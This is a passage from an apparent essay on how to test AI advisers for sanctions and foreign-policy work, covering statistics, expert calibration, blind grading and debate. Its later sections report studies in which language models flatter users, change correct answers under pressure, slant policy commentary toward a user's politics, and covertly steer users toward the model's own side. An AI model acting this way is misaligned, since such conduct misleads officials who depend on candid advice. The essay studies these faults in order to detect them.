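The office needs fewer questions if it gives both systems the same ones, because both will get most of the easy questions right and many of the hard ones wrong. Only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose the better system alone is right on 10 per cent of questions and the weaker one alone on 5 per cent. A single set of about 460 questions is then enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that a similar comparison with a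 gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same regulation provide less information than ten about different ones, because a system that misunderstands the regulation may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for related questions can make the *standard error*, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, three times as large. In that case, 900 questions are as informative as 100 independent ones. Repeating questions can't replace writing more. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two-thirds.

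Published comparisons often don't account for these problems. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. An office choosing between two adjacent models should probably decide on other grounds, such as how often each one answers "I don't know" rather than giving a wrong answer.

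An office that can pose 200 suitable live forecasting questions a year would take more than two years to collect 460 outcomes, and by then the developers would probably have replaced both models.

### What a record without errors proves

A system that handles 100 randomly chosen licence cases without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent, or one case in 33. A system with that error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of handling all 100 correctly, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Doctors use a shortcut called the *rule of three*. After *n* cases without a bad outcome, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication.

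The table applies the rule to an office that will put 100,000 questions a year to the system.

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If one error occurs during the test, the office would need about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

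These limits are deliberately pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that decision-makers who use them in further calculations can be badly misled, and should instead combine the error-free record with everything else they know. For example, if earlier versions of a system made one error in 500 similar cases, 3 per cent is far too high an estimate of the error rate after 100 error-free cases. But this approach helps least with rare disasters, because the office has little other evidence about them.

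A clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, after a system has run for some period without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will survive another period of the same length. Similarly, if every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, 100 cases without an error give about a 50 per cent chance that the next 100 will also have none.

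A track record can therefore establish ordinary competence, but it can hardly rule out rare disasters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence 520 questions without a failure provide. If a system fails either once in 100 cases or once in 200, this clean run reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it reduces those odds by only about a quarter. For advice that could start a war, even one failure in 10,000 might be far too many.

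More testing soon becomes impractical. If an expert needs two hours to write and check a question, 3,000 questions take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Engineers have run larger tests where a computer could generate the cases. Littlewood describes one on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. About 46,000 trials without a failure are needed for 99 per cent confidence that the software's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Flight-control software may have to be a hundred thousand times more reliable, which makes even automated testing impractical. Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that 10,000 copies running continuously would take about 114 years to produce one expected failure.

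Ordinary software can reduce the amount of testing needed by taking over part of the job. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if a proof rules out failures in all but a small share of cases, testers need to sample only from that share. Suppose a simple database check provably settles 90 per cent of licence cases and the AI system handles the rest. If the AI makes no errors on 300 cases sampled from its 10 per cent, the office can put an upper limit of 1 per cent on its error rate for those cases, and therefore 0.1 per cent on the overall rate.

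These calculations also assume that future cases will resemble the test. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability in one environment cannot be used to predict its reliability in another. Performance on three thousand routine licence applications is very little evidence of how good the advice would be during a naval blockade, when the rules change daily and both sides spread false information.

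### Starting again after an update

A system changes when its developer releases a new model or when the office rewrites the instructions or connects a new database. Littlewood argues that the cautious approach for safety-critical software is to treat a corrected program as a new one and count only the error-free cases since the last change, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Under this rule, an office that checks 500 cases a month and gets a new version every month could never use its track record to show that the error rate is below 0.6 per cent.

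The rule is stricter than necessary for ordinary competence, because the office can give the old and new versions the same private questions. Suppose the two versions are equally accurate, and on 5 per cent of the questions one is right and the other wrong. A test of about 770 questions would then have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the new version is no more than 2 percentage points worse. The office should choose that 2-point limit before the test. If it only looks for a significant difference and finds none, the test may have been too small to detect one.

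*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its limits in advance and, as a useful check, compares two samples of answers from the same version. If the test reports a difference between them, the test is at fault. The office also needs to hold some questions back, because staff who adjust the instructions until the score rises are fitting the system to the questions they have. They can tell whether the system has improved only by testing it on new questions.

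### What stress tests add

Random samples rarely include the cases most likely to cause a failure, so testers also run *stress tests*, for which they choose such cases deliberately. For a sanctions adviser, these cases could involve companies with nearly identical names, rules that changed the previous day, forged shipping documents, and questions that state a false premise as fact.

Stress tests are efficient because failures tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took several school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, 82 per cent of a model's failures came from variants in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. They used an algorithm to find such weak spots, tested them heavily, and then gave each failure found there less weight to correct for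 the extra testing. In the best case, random testing would have needed 156 times as many runs to estimate the failure rate as precisely.

The correction is easy to calculate by hand for a single weak spot. Suppose that 2 per cent of licence cases involve a company that has changed its name, and the system gets 10 per cent of those wrong. A random sample of 500 cases would include about ten of them and reveal about one error, which the office might dismiss as bad luck. If the office tests 500 name-change cases instead, it will find about 50 errors. It can then multiply the share of name-change cases by their error rate to calculate that these errors affect 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 per cent of all cases.

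Passing a stress test can also be strong evidence that a system is safe, if the test separates safe systems from unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, an unsafe system fails the test 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent, so passing once reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary questions to provide as much evidence about whether a system fails once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. But if safe systems fail the stress test 85 per cent of the time, passing it reduces the odds by only a third. The office should therefore try its stress test both on a system it has deliberately sabotaged, for instance with an outdated sanctions list, and on one it has good reason to think is sound.

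One reproducible failure in a stress test proves that a system can fail in that way, but no number of clean runs proves that it can't. Testers also have to know roughly where to look. Kim and colleagues could use an algorithm to search for failures because every problem had a known answer and a fixed list of features to vary. They left out models that failed too rarely on a problem to give reliable estimates. A sanctions office has no complete list of the ways a crisis can differ from its files. It can test for every kind of disaster its staff can think of, but it won't learn from the results how likely other kinds are.

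## How can competence be tested when there is no agreed answer?

A tester can mark a licence case because the rules determine the answer. Suppose that a country has moved 40,000 troops to an ally's border, and a minister asks an AI system whether to send reinforcements. Nobody has an answer key for that question, and nobody will have one next year. Testers can still learn a good deal about the adviser by scoring the parts of the question that have answers and looking for faults they can detect without an answer key.

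### Why foreign policy resists scoring

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, describe several obstacles. Governments hide their intentions and often misrepresent them, so even after the crisis a tester may not know whether the neighbour meant to attack. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened under a different decision. If the minister sends troops and no attack comes, the troops may have deterred it, or the neighbour may never have planned one.

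Goals are contested too. A government may want security, trade, legitimacy and re-election at once, and Pozniak and Sania point out that deciding what counts as success is partly political.

Researchers have published little on these problems. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Five did so directly, including the wargame studies by Rivera and Lamparth. The other seven used proxies, such as the strategy games Diplomacy and Civilization. The count is probably a bit low, because the five leave out a 2025 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues that Pozniak and Sania themselves cite, and a search of published papers cannot find secret government tests. Even five times as many would be less than one in 1,000 of the papers screened.

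Their proposal is to stop asking whether a system is good at foreign policy and to test small, bounded tasks instead. They suggest five: mapping the actors and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft agreements, and monitoring whether states comply. For each task, researchers would write a *task card* that sets out what the system gets, what it must produce and how to score it. A card for detecting escalation might look like this, with invented details:

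| Part of the card | The border crisis |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A state announces a ten-day exercise and moves 40,000 troops to its neighbour's border |
| Signals | Field hospitals have arrived, but the state has not called up reservists |
| Distortions | The tester adds a forged attack order and an old satellite photo with a new date |
| Where the system should express doubt | No document shows whether the leaders have decided to attack |
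| Output | The probability of an attack within 30 days, with a link to the evidence for each claim |
| Human role | An analyst checks the links and decides whether to warn ministers |
| Scored directly | Whether the system spots the fakes and its links support its claims; over many past cases, its calibration and false alarms |
| Judged by experts | Whether it gives sensible weight to the hospitals and the missing reservists |
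| Left unscored | What the leaders secretly intended, if no attack came |

The tester made the fakes, so they can score the system on them with complete confidence. The card for generating options would check whether the list includes options that avoid escalation, which would have exposed the missing concessions in Payne's games.

The drawback is that someone has to combine the results. Pozniak and Sania leave that to an accountable official, who could reach a bad conclusion even if the system did well on every card. None of the cards covers how much risk of war the minister should accept to protect an ally.

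### Seed questions

A *seed question* is one whose answer the tester knows and the adviser does not. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight human experts by their answers to such questions, described in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018). In the border crisis, one seed question might be how many vehicles the neighbour moved in last year's exercise, if the defence ministry knows the figure but has not published it. Each expert gives a low number that he or she thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle number that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high number that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

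About nine in ten true values should then fall between an expert's low and high numbers. If three out of ten fall outside, the expert may have been unlucky, because a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly 7 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated expert would have five or more fall outside only 0.2 per cent of the time. Cooke's accuracy score is a probability of this kind that also takes the middle numbers into account. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since a range like "between zero and a million vehicles" probably contains the true value but is useless. Analysts multiply the two scores and use the result to weight the expert's answers to the questions the analysts care about. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

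Most experts do badly on the seed questions. In 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Analysts could not have identified the poor performers by asking their colleagues, because experts' ratings of each other reflect experience and publications but not performance on the seed questions. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, analysts gave all the weight to two of the nine experts. The weighted panel had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a panel that counted everyone equally. This comparison favors the weighted panel, because the analysts used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to score the result.

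Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, looked at 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The middle estimates of weighted panels were 65 per cent better than a simple average of the experts' middle estimates. Most of that gain came from using the experts' full ranges, since combining those with equal weights already gave an improvement of 46 per cent.

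*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied the method to public policy. It used past changes in food prices as seed questions, then weighted the experts' forecasts of prices after Brexit by how well each expert had answered those questions.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested a version of Cooke's method on language models, using multiple-choice exam questions. They weighted each model by the probabilities it had given to the right answers on the seed questions, so a confident mistake greatly reduced its weight. The weights made little difference in a panel of three strong models. In a panel of seven models of mixed quality, a majority vote was right on 84.2 per cent of the harder exam's questions, and the weighted panel on 87.8 per cent. The best single model scored 88.0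 per cent, so the weights mostly kept weaker models from lowering the panel's score. However, the weighted panel made confident mistakes on only 1.8 per cent of questions, compared with 3.3 per cent for the best model.

Seed questions are useful only if skill at answering them predicts skill at the real question. General-knowledge questions don't work. Colson and Cooke say that experts do no better than other people on questions like the population of Venice, and that their answers don't predict how they will do in their own field. For an AI system, the answers must also be missing from its training data, which rules out most published statistics.

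Another problem is that closely related seeds provide less evidence about an expert than the same number of independent ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed a study of political violence whose 21 seeds included the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. A worldwide surge in terrorism would make a good expert look wrong about all eight regions. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds provided as much evidence as about 11 independent ones, or between 8 and 15 under other assumptions. Adding more seeds of the same kind would not have helped much. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds can provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones.

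All 15 experts who answered every question in that study had accuracy scores below 0.001. After Calleo's correction, the best expert reached 0.047, and the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated. This weakens the case for using human experts on political violence as the standard for judging AI. Colson and Cooke themselves warn that there may be no predictive expertise to find where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Seed questions would then identify the least bad adviser, who might still be too inaccurate to rely on.

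### Can the adviser tell one crisis from another?

It is possible to look for signs of expertise without knowing any answers at all. A competent judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case on different occasions. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined these two requirements in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) as the *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index*, or CWS:

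discrimination between cases ÷ inconsistency on repeats

Suppose that three advisers each rate the risk of war in three crises from 0 to 100, and rate each crisis again a week later without seeing their first answers:

| Crisis | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing dispute | 10, 14 | 22, 42 | 70, 74 |
| Naval blockade | 40, 44 | 32, 52 | 40, 44 |
| Troops massing at a border | 70, 74 | 42, 62 | 10, 14 |
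| **CWS index** | **225** | **1** | **225** |

Adviser A's average ratings are 12, 42 and 72, with a variance of 900. Multiplying by 2, because each average comes from two ratings, gives a discrimination of 1,800. The two ratings of each crisis differ by 4, so their variance is 4² ÷ 2 = 8, and the index is 1,800 ÷ 8 = 225. Adviser B's averages are only 10 points apart while the repeats differ by 20, so the index is 200 ÷ 200 = 1, which is typical of numbers picked at random.

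Weiss and Shanteau showed in two studies that the index separated experts from non-experts. It also does fairly well on tasks that have a right answer. Among twelve experienced golfers putting at a target, those with a higher index tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.68), even though the calculation used only how far each ball rolled and not where the target was.

Adviser C rates a fishing dispute as far more dangerous than an army at the border, yet still scores 225 on the index. A system that rated crises by the length of the briefing could score just as high. A low index is therefore a good reason to reject an adviser, but a high one doesn't show that the adviser is rating crises by how dangerous they are.

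An AI system can also appear consistent only because its temperature is set to zero. It may then give the same rating every time, so inconsistency is zero and the index is infinite. Testers should therefore reword the briefing between repeats.

### Answers that contradict each other

An adviser's answers can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, the chance that the ally will ask for troops if there is an attack at 50 per cent, and the overall chance of such a request at 10 per cent. The first two numbers imply an overall chance of at least 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5), so at least one of the three must be wrong. A tester can see this without knowing anything about the region. Similarly, an attack by March can't be more likely than an attack by June. Friedman used paired questions about ISIS and Boko Haram to check human officials in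 this way.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the simplest such check to find mistakes that two models share. The researchers gave 15 openly available models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and the tester can count it without knowing which statement is true. In the models' written answers, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and the check alone was enough to prove that at least 11 per cent were.

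The gap between those two figures comes from wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which both models accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs. In six of those ten, they also accept the true statement, and the check catches the mistake. In the other four, they reject the true statement, so their answers are as consistent as a correct pair and the check misses the mistake. Models trained to be consistent make almost all their mistakes in this second way, so the check catches very few of them.

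An adviser on war who wrongly believes that a neighbouring country is bluffing could give a hundred mutually consistent probabilities, all distorted by that belief.

### Grading without knowing the author

Experts can judge the parts of a recommendation that no formula can score. For a fair test, an office could give the same file to the AI system and to several experienced officials, and ask each for a one-page recommendation. Someone else would remove the names and put all the pages into the same format. At least two experts would then grade each page on whether the facts are right, whether it considers the main alternatives, and whether the conclusion follows from the government's stated aim. They should also guess whether the system or an official wrote it. If half the pages come from the system and the experts guess right only about half the time, they could not tell the system's pages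 from the officials'.

Hiding the author is worthwhile because people weigh the same advice differently when they think a machine produced it. A wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025 shows how much harder the results are to interpret without this precaution. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage of the boarding.

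The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then assessed how realistic this was. They recognised the mixture of legal claims and deniable pressure, but several thought the AI's Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, unlike the models in Payne's games, and never used the personal brinkmanship the experts associate with Vladimir Putin. Wolfe points out that the instructions penalised escalation, which may explain much of this restraint.

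The reviewers also caught plain errors. The AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché noticed that the convention does not provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

I put much more weight on those errors than on the verdict about realism, because anyone can check them against the convention. Everyone who judged the AI's Russia knew that it was an AI, there were no numerical scores, and no human team played Russia for comparison. A blind version could mix the AI's moves with moves written by Russia experts. If the graders found the human moves too rational as well, we would learn little about AI from their complaint.

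Blind grading still measures only what experts find convincing. Graders will tend to favor a portrayal of Russia that matches their expectations, and Tetlock's findings are a reason to doubt those expectations.

### Attacking the advice

Another approach is to have a person or a second AI system challenge the recommendation by looking for a false premise, a missing option or a fact that would reverse the conclusion. The adviser replies, and the official reads both the criticism and the reply. In a more elaborate version, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Proponents hope that a bad argument is easier to expose than to defend.

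GSSR's *From Laboratories to Language Models*, an essay in a Georgetown University journal, suggests a similar rule for human analysts. Readers could require analysts to submit each argument to a leading AI model and publish its objections in an appendix. If an analyst ignored a strong objection that the model kept raising, readers could treat this as negligence. The essay dates from the time of GPT-4 and reports no trial of the idea, but it identifies a real advantage, since a critic may raise objections that would never occur to the analyst. The Latvian attaché did this in the Arctic game by objecting to a legal claim that sounded plausible enough to start a debate among the allies.

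How an AI adviser responds to criticism is much less informative than what the critic finds. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) challenged several OpenAI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 always switched to the answer the rebuttal argued for, whether that meant moving from B to A or from A to B. An official who saw only one of these exchanges would have thought that the critic had exposed a mistake. GPT-4.1 did hold firm in another comparison, where it always switched from C to B but never from B to C. The samples were small.

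A tester can measure how strongly a retraction suggests that an answer was wrong by having the critic attack both right and wrong answers to questions whose answers are known. If the adviser retracts 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones, a retraction triples the odds that the original answer was wrong. If it retracts every answer, a retraction gives no information about whether the original was wrong. The critic needs the same test, because a critic that reports a serious flaw in every memo is as useless as one that never reports any.

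### Nine models, two opinions

All this assumes that the critic can see what the adviser missed. But models often share mistakes, as the test on Colombian law showed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence agreement between models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer from 100 people.

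The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models would hardly help, because with that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for its best member, and on two further sets of questions the best member was more accurate than the panel.

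When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they agreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Suppose two advisers wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Gorbett and colleagues show that the share of false claims that both accept is

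*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two independent advisers each accept 10 per cent of false claims, both would accept only 1 per cent. In one of the researchers' comparisons, based on the models' internal states, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those correlations, the formula gives 4.2 and 3.3 per cent. Halving the second adviser's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the figure to 2.9 per cent. So it is usually better to choose a more accurate second adviser than one from a different family.

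*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but comparing two of them is less likely to reveal the mistakes that remain.

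If the minister gets the same answer from nine models, that the neighbour is bluffing, it would be prudent to count it as about two independent opinions. Even two may be too many, since Kohli's figure comes from a very different task. A military attaché who has talked to officers in the neighbour's capital would probably add more than a tenth model, because he or she has different evidence.

### From theorems to wars

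In late 2026 AI systems proved major mathematical results that the best human mathematicians had failed to prove. Systems this intelligent may still give bad advice about a border crisis.

This argument has some merit. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated across models, so a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at law, science and programming too. Forecasting has improved along with other abilities. An official who has to choose between two systems and knows only their mathematics scores should pick the one with the higher score.

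But a correlation shows which models do better than others, and the minister needs to know how good the advice is. The correlation would be just as high if every model scored 40 points lower on policy than on mathematics. All the benchmarks behind it also have answer keys, so the argument still has to establish that the pattern extends to questions without them. AI systems can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people, like the models that excelled at logical deduction but miscounted coffee mugs.

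The psychologists Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition: a regular environment and long practice with prompt feedback. These conditions are a better guide to when skill in one field should inspire trust in another. The two had started from opposite positions. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds. They also agreed that an expert's own confidence is not a reliable sign of skill.

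Mathematics meets both conditions about as well as any subject could. Its rules don't change, and a program can check a formal proof quickly, so developers can train a system on an enormous number of attempts with reliable feedback on each. War meets neither condition, because comparable cases are scarce, the lessons of a crisis remain in dispute for decades, and opponents study what you did last time and do something else. Some military tasks, such as working out how much fuel a convoy needs, are much closer to mathematics, and I expect the skill to carry over well to those.

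Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but an AI system can also reason explicitly from the history and theory in its training data. Mathematical ability should make it better at detecting that a conclusion doesn't follow or that three probabilities can't all be right. It helps much less with establishing whether the premises are true. A plan that wrongly assumes a neighbouring country will back down can fail even if the reasoning from that assumption is flawless.

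The proofs are also a weak precedent for deference, because people can check a proof they could never have found, or have a program check it. They don't need to judge how intelligent its author is before accepting the result. The minister can't check the advice to send reinforcements in this way.

Testers could settle part of this question fairly easily by giving a few dozen models the same unpublished seed questions about past border crises and checking how well the models' mathematics scores predict their results. A strong relationship would support relying on models with higher mathematics scores for the facts and forecasts in a recommendation. It would not show whether those models are any better at deciding what to recommend, because there are no agreed answers against which to score that decision.

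## Can a knowledgeable system still give slanted or insincere advice?

A good score on seed questions shows that a system has the knowledge to advise well, but not that it will use that knowledge for every user. An adviser also needs *candour*, the habit of giving the same honest judgement whoever asks and whatever they hope to hear. A general who expects an offensive to fail but tells an eager minister that it will succeed is competent but not candid. Testers can look for a similar fault in an AI system without settling whether it has beliefs. They ask a question neutrally, ask it again with the user's opinion added, and check whether the answer changes.

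### How agreement gets rewarded

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures it separately from ignorance. To make sure a model knows the answer, the researchers keep only the questions it answers correctly both before and after they swap the options. The sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which the model switches its answer in response to at least one wrong opinion from the user. All three models tested had a higher rate when the opinion was repeated over several rounds than when it was stated once.

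Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions about a region, but gets 120 of those 800 wrong when the user voices a wrong opinion. Its sycophancy rate is 15 per cent. An ordinary test would measure its accuracy as 80 per cent, but officials who voice a wrong opinion, and so most need correcting, would get the right answer only 68 per cent of the time.

Training with human raters is a likely cause of sycophancy. Raters choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the main model learns to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks for the sources of sycophancy in this preference data, in how developers specify and use the judge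 that scores the answers, and in the personal context that a finished system receives.

Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose they choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. In a standard version of this training, the best-scoring model gives the agreeable answer with odds of

starting odds × (3 ÷ 2)^(1/*β*)

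where *β* is a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. With even starting odds and *β* = 1, the model agrees 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters preferred. With *β* = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it agrees 98 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this extreme and also rewards accuracy, but developers can still get it wrong. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's own published rules prohibited this, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out.

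### Measurements on policy questions

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 American policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each dilemma came with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. The models commented on each news item first on its own, then with a user's first-person opinion, a description of the user's political group, or both. Three AI judges rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

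When the user expressed a right-leaning opinion, Llama 3.3's comments were 10.3 points further to the right than when the user expressed a left-leaning one. The gap for Qwen3-32B was only 1.1 points, and Kimi K2.5 moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion. When the user gave no opinion, 9 per cent of comments presented one side's facts or arguments and left out the other's. That share rose to 28 per cent when the user gave an opinion, and to 39 per cent when the user also gave a political identity. An official might check every sentence in such a comment and find no error.

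All 13 models also shifted their answers when given only the user's political group, and those that shifted most in response to the group tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5, which shifted little in response to opinions, gave answers that differed by 15.8 points between groups. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and one other model still moved about 7 points to the right. So an official who keeps an opinion out of the prompt may still get slanted advice if the system has a profile of them or a record of earlier conversations.

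These results warrant some caution because the AI judges' scores correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments. The American left-right scale also differs from the choice between restraint and force, and nobody has shown that a model treats a defence official as it treats a conservative voter.

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) also tested six models and found that they were more sycophantic when the user sounded more committed to a view. Commands had the strongest effect, so "Confirm that we should board" is more likely to get a sycophantic answer than "We might board." A general instruction not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired. Having the model reason through counterfactual versions of the question worked better.

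### Following the user, pushing a side, or giving no verdict

A model can also slant advice towards its own side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) used 220 contested questions, 50 about public policy, to measure both tendencies in six models. They first forced each model to pick one of two positions and treated its usual pick as its own side. In new conversations, they then had a user lean towards one of the positions and ask for help.

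Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, which the researchers arranged so that positive scores favoured the model's own side. Suppose a model's own side is to impose sanctions. Its reply scores +3 when the user leans towards sanctions and −1 when the user leans against them. Two numbers describe this pair:

- the influence of the model's own side is the average, (3 + (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1;
- the influence of the user's side is half the difference, (3 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 2.

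A model that always flattered the user would score 0 and 4, and one that always argued for its own side would score 4 and 0. When the researchers asked only for the best case for one side, all six models scored close to 0 and 4, so they could all argue either way. They behaved very differently when a user wanted help thinking a question through. The last column of the table covers all topics, not just policy.

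| Model | Usual behaviour on policy questions | Replies criticising the user's position that state a view as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Follows the user | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Follows the user | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | Follows the user | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | Moves towards its own side | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gives no verdict | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Gives no verdict | 0% |

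Claude and Muse each gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of their policy replies. But when the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Claude on only 4 per cent. A model that gives a neutral reply may therefore still have a firm position.

Across all topics and models, 46 per cent of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position when the user disagreed with the model's own side, compared with 16 per cent when the user agreed. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not present any view as its own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering. The term is a little harsh, because a good objection is not deceptive just because it omits the words "I think". The gap between 46 and 16 per cent is harder to defend, since users see only one reply and cannot know that the criticism depends on which side the model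 would pick.

The models followed users somewhat less when the user faced the decision personally than when the same question was hypothetical. This is mildly encouraging for officials, who usually face the decision themselves. The researchers ran the models with little or no reasoning before the answer, so they may behave differently with more reasoning.

### When the official already has a favourite

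Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that boarding a ship is the better choice. A candid adviser would support boarding in 80 per cent of cases where it is better and in 30 per cent where it is not. A sycophantic adviser would support it in 98 per cent of cases where it is better and in 90 per cent where it is not.

| | Candid adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that boarding is better if the adviser supports it | 80% | 62% |
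| Chance that boarding is better if the adviser opposes it | 30% | 23% |

The sycophantic adviser's support for a plan, like that of Goldman's "non-discriminating reflector", is almost no evidence that the plan is good. It does harm when an official mistakes it for candid support and is 80 per cent confident when only 62 per cent is justified. However, opposition from the sycophantic adviser is stronger evidence than opposition from the candid one. Such a system nearly always agrees with the official, so its objection to a plan deserves close attention.

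Sycophantic advice can still be useful, because a knowledgeable flatterer may mention facts the official had missed. But officials should expect some flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o agreed with and flattered users more, on average across 30 tasks, than a neutral adviser would.

### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standards that reject sycophancy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should convey exactly as much confidence as it has, even if that conflicts with a government body's position. Claude also must not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, a rule that would cover the missing facts that Fu and colleagues measured.

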